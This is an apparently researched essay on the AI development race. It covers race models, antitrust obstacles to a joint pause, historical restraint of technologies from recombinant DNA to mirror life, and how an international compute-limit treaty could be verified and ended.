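*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can at any time change how fast they develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own models improve and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's models improve.

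Fudenberg and Koh compare a strategy of always racing with one of pacing, and find three cases, depending on the rate at which disasters strike during a race:

| Rate of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| In between | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle case is like the two-developer example with *d* above 1/4. In the last case, the danger is so great that a leader gains from slowing briefly even if its rival never slows. The two-developer example has no such case, because a developer there always gains more from racing than from pacing alone.

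When the rate of disaster is low, both companies earn more by racing than they would by pacing together, so they race because they prefer to, not because competition has trapped them. But the model leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster. A risk too small to worry the two companies could still be far too large for the public. In that case an agreement between the companies wouldn't help, and a government would have to make them slow down.

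Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information to Armstrong and colleagues. If companies can hide new models until release, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer that delay, the harder it is to keep both companies pacing. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners, but a team has less to fear from pausing if it learns that its rival has paused.

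The number of companies still matters in newer models of the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. In their model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger of an accident, but they would also concentrate control of frontier models, which worries people who fear an AI-enabled coup.

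*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, starting when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ending when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the best speed for all three together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

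Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the value of a head start so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The figures therefore aren't evidence that real companies race. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. The comparison is more useful for showing why companies go too fast. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and also wants to take the commercial prize from the others. In the 75% case, neither motive alone would produce nearly the same speed.

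Gan also finds that if all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This conflicts with most advice about misuse, because publication would help criminals. It would also help foreign rivals, which Gan acknowledges but leaves out of the model.

Real people may not weigh risks as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices, but the researchers' prediction about how the level of risk would matter was wrong. The participants weren't running AI companies, so this is weak evidence about executives. Still, it suggests that a developer who is losing may choose unsafe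 development even when convinced of the danger.

### Stopping alone

Anthropic has said that if one company paused alone, this would change which company leads but wouldn't give the world the wider deliberation it needs. It has also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Felstead (2026) quotes both statements in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and also describes the 2023 open letter that asked every company to pause for six months. No company did, although the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures.

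Whether a pause by one company backfires depends on how its rivals respond. In the two-developer example with *d* = 1/2, if one developer stops first and the other can see this, the other gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it should pace too. The first developer has removed the doubt that kept them both racing. But if the second developer believes that *d* is only 10%, it expects 3.6 from racing and keeps racing. Stopping alone therefore works best when rivals can see the pause and already take the danger seriously, and worst against a rival that is close behind and unworried, which is the kind Anthropic warns about.

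The rival might speed up at first even if the pause is going to work. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both pace. Someone who saw only the middle of this process would probably think the pause had failed. The leader will do this only if AI isn't already too far ahead of safety research. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, which is an argument for slowing early.

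In Gan's model with three companies, if one almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A small cut by one company makes the other two speed up if the prize for winning is worth less than three times what each company would have without it. With only two companies, the rival always slows down a little.

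A developer also loses less by slowing down than by stopping if nobody follows. Amodei argued, in a passage quoted by ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Suppose slowing down instead of stopping raises the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 0.5. With *d* = 1/2, pacing is then worthwhile if the probability that the other developer paces is above one third, rather than above one half. A developer that isn't sure its rivals will pace may therefore be willing to slow down when it wouldn't stop.

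*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't even in a country's own interest, because it makes the country's opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a developer deciding how fast to move can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed.

### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

The American and Chinese governments have described their aims for AI differently, although people who say the two countries are racing usually assume that both want to build superintelligence first. The American government called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and ABC News reports that President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins." China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with targets for how widely people would use it.

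The companies are more alike. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, said in 2025 that he was aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government could also adopt that goal if it thought the United States was close to reaching it, and its published plans may not reveal everything it is doing. So the evidence doesn't settle whether China's government is racing for superintelligence. If American officials assume that it is, they may help to start such a race.

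The governments also talk about the danger differently. Trump has dismissed the industry's warnings, while President Xi Jinping said at their September summit that AI must always be "under human control". Xi's remark is limited evidence of concern, because a leader can want AI to stay under control and also believe that this will be easy. China has also been suspicious of American proposals to slow down, calling them a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes drastic joint action very difficult.

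A difference in beliefs can start a race by itself. Suppose one government thinks *d* is 50% and the other thinks 10%. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and races as well, because otherwise it gets nothing. Its caution makes no difference until the other government changes its mind, so evidence of danger will do most good if it persuades the less worried side.

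A government might race even if it worries about losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They would also have economic reasons to continue. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. But democratic governments also answer to the public, and a Pew poll in February 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

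### Antitrust law

American companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm of such an agreement against its benefits, but they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause closely resembles one. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it doesn't run this risk.

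A promise to pause, outside checks and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more likely to hold. They would also help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. A court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would endanger the public. A company that loses an antitrust case of this kind can owe three times the damage it caused.

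On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also cite the July letter on pacing as an early sign of coordination, although its signers were asking the government for help.

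Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had already warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that it suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

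Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Many preferred official guidance on what companies may do together, but Just Security warns that getting an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

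Antitrust law can delay or weaken a private agreement, but Congress can change the law. Felstead thinks the problem would largely disappear if a law required companies to stop when their models reached certain capabilities, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. The Sherman Act also doesn't prevent the American government from making a treaty with China.

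## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

People have held back other technologies that promised wealth or military strength. Katja Grace listed some of these cases in 2022. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas has a working list of about 160 possible cases, and he says many of them need much more analysis.

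Almost every restraint on a technology has violators. A violation defeats the restraint if it causes the harm the restraint was meant to prevent, or if it leads everyone else to stop complying. If the harm is small and the others keep complying, the violation only weakens the restraint.

### Scientists who held back

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year and soon began to relax them, because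 the feared accidents hadn't happened.

The pause therefore lasted about seven months, but the rules it produced had lasted nearly 50 years when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk work. Researchers broke the rules at least once. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with a certified piece, so the breach did little damage to the rules. The episode is a good precedent for a short pause to write safety rules, but a weak one for a halt lasting decades, because few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet.

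Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many countries banned the cloning of babies. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why human cloning has remained off limits. But hardly anyone had much to gain from cloning a baby, since most attempts at cloning animals fail and people who can't conceive have other treatments.

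In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint on editing embryos failed for those three children, because nobody can undo the changes to their genes. But no rush of imitators followed, so the restraint weakened only slightly in the world as a whole. It may now be weakening further for commercial reasons, since by 2025 American start-ups were openly raising money for embryo-editing research.

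A taboo among scientists can also disappear quickly. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country has done it, partly because most climate scientists opposed even the research that could show whether it was safe. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on publishing such research. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa. The reluctance to use the technology remained after the taboo on research ended.

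### Treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful treaty against a profitable technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Fairly few companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

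In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make foam. Air monitoring exposed the violation even though the factories responsible were hard to find on the ground. Emissions fell again after the discovery, so the breach did only limited damage to the treaty.

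Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once expected. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Many states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because an ally with nuclear weapons had promised to defend them, as a substitute for having their own. Four states have seriously weakened this restraint without ending it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

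The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal went on growing until the 1980s. A similar agreement for AI would stop new companies from reaching the frontier while the leaders carried on. The closest nuclear equivalent to a halt was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of these works describe the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to keep the United States ahead, and that the 1968 treaty became possible only after each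 superpower could destroy the other.

China could easily see an American proposal to halt AI in the same way, especially if the United States kept its export controls and its lead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by giving China an equal say from the start. Other countries might still object, because they would have no say at first.

The worst failure involved biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and others. The convention banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad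 meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

This breach defeated the treaty inside the Soviet Union for about 20 years, but the treaty still worked elsewhere, because most countries kept their promise and the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. That is little comfort to people who want a treaty on AI, because the United States lost little from the Soviet cheating only while its nuclear weapons could deter an attack. A country that kept to an AI halt while a rival secretly built superintelligence might have no way to deter that rival.

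*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI with inspections. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, killing many people, but other countries didn't go back to making them. Their armies had little reason to, because gas works poorly against soldiers with protective equipment.

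### American nuclear power

The United States has completed only two nuclear power reactors that were started after 1978, both in Georgia and begun in 2013, according to the nuclear case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Nobody banned new ones, but regulators kept adding safety rules, often while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulation probably wasn't the only cause, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly than power companies had expected.

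Nuclear power stalled in the United States but flourished in France, another rich country. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives typical construction times of 65 to 90 months for one French series of reactors, while American reactors of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. AI Impacts estimates that American nuclear rules cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year and cause thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, mostly because coal and gas pollute the air.

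The halt lasted partly because it deprived American builders of the practice that normally improves their work and lowers their costs. Korzekwa adds that regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for the good things they prevented. He found the same pattern in the ethics boards that rarely let researchers infect volunteers to test vaccines, even during the covid pandemic. An AI regulator with these incentives could slow AI a great deal without anyone voting for a halt, and might also block useful systems for no good reason.

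This case shows that a country can stop building a valuable technology for 35 years without a treaty. But the United States wasn't racing anyone to build power stations, and it had plenty of coal and gas. The halt may be ending, partly because of AI. In May 2025 the White House ordered reform of the nuclear regulator, and the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises governments for weakening nuclear safety rules to power AI.

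### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to stop anyone from creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not attack it, so it could spread without limit.

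Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that 38 researchers had called in December 2024 for a halt to work on creating mirror organisms. Some of them had been trying to make these organisms. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds, and says the group included recipients of an American government grant to build mirror cells. Their example matters for AI because many of the people who warn of its dangers also build it. But Adamala and Kay gave up a project that was probably at least ten years from success, while halting AI would mean giving up a business with billions of dollars in revenue.

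The restraint on mirror life is still mostly voluntary. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the scientists who had called for restraint knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders had refused to pay for it. A UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium, but the main scientific bodies hadn't declared one. In July the United States Government (2026) barred federal money for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September that no government had yet banned the research by law. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described mirror life as still hypothetical in November and reported a possible way of detecting it.

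The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let a wider range of people attempt it, Science Focus reports. Drug developers want mirror molecules because the body breaks them down more slowly. Some also want a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it would make such drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, thinks it should be easy to agree not to create mirror life itself, but much harder to agree which of the useful steps towards it to forbid. The problem is worse for AI, because almost every step towards superintelligence also makes a better product.

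Broad rules have drawbacks too. Huxiu reports that 40 American projects stopped in 2025 under an earlier order against dangerous research on pathogens, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, thought the July policy was worded so vaguely that it could prove too loose or too strict.

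Supporters of the halt argue in a Think Global Health article that self-restraint by scientists isn't enough. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined person from using the technology once it exists. This is close to the claim that people seeking power will train AI on behaviours others exclude, but the supporters treat it as a reason to act early.

### Comparing the cases

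The table sets the main cases beside frontier AI. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Who could do it | Value to them | Substitutes | Detecting a breach | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories at first | Mostly scientific at first | Safer experiments | Hard | 7 months, then decades of rules |
| Human cloning | Specialist laboratories | Low | Fertility treatment | Hard before a birth | Since 1997 |
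| Edited babies | Many laboratories | Low so far | Embryo screening | Hard unless announced | One known offender, in 2018 |
| CFCs | A few dozen companies | High, commercial | Good | Fairly easy, from the air | Since the late 1980s |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Very high, military | Allies' protection | Moderate | Since 1968, with exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Limited, military | Nuclear weapons, for some | Hard | Since the 1970s, except in the Soviet Union and perhaps a few other states |
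| New US reactors | A few companies | High, commercial | Coal and gas | Very easy | About 35 years |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Low | Mirror molecules without cells | Uncertain | Since 2024 |
| Frontier AI | 10 to 20 organisations | Very high, both kinds | Existing and specialised AI, in part | Easier for large data centres | No halt yet |

A technology's value and the availability of substitutes seem to matter more than the number of actors capable of developing it. Many laboratories could have edited embryos and hardly any did, while the biological weapons ban failed because of one very large state. People gave up CFCs because they could keep their refrigerators, and most states could do without nuclear weapons because they had other protection. When a technology was very valuable, people usually settled for less than a worldwide halt, such as limiting the number of nuclear states or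 stopping reactor construction in one country, the United States.

No case in the table combines very high commercial and military value with a complete and lasting worldwide halt. Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence are therefore asking for something new, but there are too few cases to tell how unlikely such a halt is.

### How people choose the cases

Lists of restrained technologies can mislead because people usually compile them by looking for restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to collect cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harm to others. That is a sensible way to study how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds. That would require a count of all serious attempts, which nobody has made. If all of Maas's 160 candidates turned out to be real,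 the success rate would be 80% with 200 serious attempts but 8% with 2,000.

Many of the cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had poor batteries. The nuclear-powered aircraft on his list was expensive as well as dangerous. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of cases last updated in 2023, lists only three examples of resisted temptation that researchers had investigated. It lists others, including CFCs and genetic engineering of humans, as merely plausible.

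Maas points out a bias in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they abandoned, which get little mention in historical records, if any. Few people know that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, or that three countries gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. People may also decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so overlook the fact that someone chose to abandon it. Maas concludes that history should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

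These biases matter less for refuting the claim that valuable technologies always get built. One good counterexample is enough, however the researcher found it, and American nuclear power is a fairly good one. Sharpe (2025) uses past restraint in roughly this way in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, to argue that inevitability is a choice rather than a physical law. The biases matter much more when forecasting whether governments will halt AI.

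### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

AI lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier. Maas notes that countries have often abandoned technologies that took long to develop, had an uncertain payoff and yielded no profitable products along the way. Restraint was also easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI companies sell each new model and use the money to build the next, and several of them compete. Public opinion is a partial exception, since polls show that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

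Korzekwa also expects companies to profit more easily from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering. His biggest doubt about his own examples is that much of the benefit went to society in general. Nuclear power would have given millions of people cleaner air, but no company could charge them for it. Companies' incentive to pursue these technologies may therefore have been much smaller than the trillions of dollars sometimes at stake.

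AI is also general-purpose, so it is harder to say what a ban covers. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. AI is also harder to contain than a reactor because part of it is software, and a thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere. Tight security might not prevent such a theft, since it didn't keep Soviet spies out of the wartime atomic bomb project.

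The most worrying difference is how much harm one failure could do. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that most builders obey removes most of the danger. He Jiankui's breach affected three children. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a restraint as successful as the one on nuclear power, or even on CFCs, might not be enough. This objection applies mainly to a permanent halt, because a delay can be useful even if someone eventually breaks it, provided people have used the time well.

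Supporters of a halt can reply to the other objections. Frontier AI still depends on scarce hardware, which governments can control more easily than software. Copying spreads only models that already exist, so it wouldn't undo a halt on new ones. A halt also needn't cover every use of AI, just as the nuclear treaty doesn't cover every use of uranium.

Attitudes can also change suddenly. Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation in that accident. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing about half of the German plants led to more than $3 billion in costs and 1,100 deaths a year. A frightening accident can therefore make a rich country give up something valuable. But Germany's decision probably did more harm than good, and a public frightened by AI might also choose the wrong restriction.

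This history gives little support for one country stopping alone. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Sharpe's essay, supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He applies the same reasoning to AI. The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is weak evidence for acting alone. The United States acted first and suffered no great harm, but it had nuclear weapons to rely on, and its example didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

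## Whether an agreement on AI could be verified and enforced

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for so long partly because the 1972 convention didn't provide for inspections. People who want an agreement on AI have therefore put a lot of work into how each side could check on the other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for a government that secretly spends billions of dollars on cheating. They want to make cheating so slow and expensive that a forbidden training run takes, for example, a hundred times as long, but they don't expect to make it impossible.

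They think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, although most of the methods they describe need years of development. Inspectors can often do the job of missing technology if governments let them in. The table gives some of their estimates:

| What each side needs to know | Ready within a year | Needs longer |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | A register of chips, and inspectors who count them | Chips that report their own location (2–4 years) |
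| What large clusters are doing | Inspectors on site, with the chips switched off if necessary | Monitoring devices beside chips (2–3 years) or built into them (3–5 years) |
| Whether secret sites exist | Satellites, spies and whistleblowers | No estimate |
| Whether research continues | Interviews, whistleblowers and keeping track of experts | AI systems that review secret code (1–4 years) |

Inspection is still the most dependable of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but notes that it requires many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

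### Finding the chips

Governments would begin by declaring their AI chips. Inspectors would count a sample and install cameras to make sure no chips left the building. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

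But millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but most of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to ordinary small owners.

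Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000. Their estimate that satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips is based on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

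How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 100 could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing Aguirre's cap, but enforcing the treaty's cap would depend almost entirely on tracking the chips.

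Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search thoroughly only once, at the start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test methods that a treaty could later adopt.

### Checking what the chips are doing

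Inspectors could fairly easily verify a halt that required every AI chip to be switched off, but few governments would accept one. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training.

To help verify an agreement, the owner of a data centre could log everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun parts of the log in another data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. The inspectors would then work out how much computing the log doesn't account for.

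A low cap would require inspectors to account for nearly every chip. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors could account for only 95% of them, the other 5% would still be enough for a training run 16 times larger than the treaty allows, so they would have to account for 99.7%. Aguirre's cap would be much easier to verify, because the whole cluster couldn't reach it within a year.

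Another way is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Answering users' questions in text moves little data in or out of a group, but training a large model across many groups moves a great deal. Scher and Thiergart find this approach promising because it requires only small changes to existing equipment and doesn't require inspectors to see secret code. However, the slow connections might also block harmless work with images and video. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so the draft treaty would need smaller groups or other checks as well.

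Engineers could also put each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors it. Each country would have to believe that the other hadn't built in a secret weakness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that cheats could get round such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Some of that research is under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip, some of them made while the chip ran training hidden within work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could compare the record with the owner's log. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared chips.

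### Finding secret research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check that banned research has stopped. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites his colleague Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce around half of the new methods in two leading models. Inspectors could not reliably find every cluster that small.

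Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. If most big clusters are monitored, inspectors can review the training code there for methods that nobody knew before the halt. This would stop a secret project that had to borrow computing power, but not one with its own big cluster.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues point out that success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. The huge staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme kept the programme's size secret for years.

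Combining methods would make a secret project more likely to be exposed. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. But a government that can frighten its staff into silence can probably also coach them for interviews, so the real chance would be lower. Governments also have to use the powers they have. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

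The verification methods that are ready today mostly rely on people who might reveal violations. Scher notes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips but no human experts. If governments wait until then to agree to a halt, it will be much harder to verify.

### How an agreement would end

Before signing an agreement, governments will want to know how they could withdraw from it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to limit training compute. Some countries outside the agreement could still build frontier AI, though much less easily. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

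For Finke, the purpose of such an agreement is to make AI development safe enough to continue. That takes safety research and preparation for misuse, unemployment and other upheavals. Members can't agree on when they have succeeded unless they agree on which dangers they are trying to reduce. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke examined set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly deal with dissatisfied members who want to leave.

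Finke compares several conditions for relaxing the limit:

| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
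| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparing for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Basing the end of a limit on AI on how well prepared the world is would track the danger most accurately, but experts don't agree on how much preparation would be enough. If the limit ended on a fixed date, developers could spend the last months getting ready to race. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

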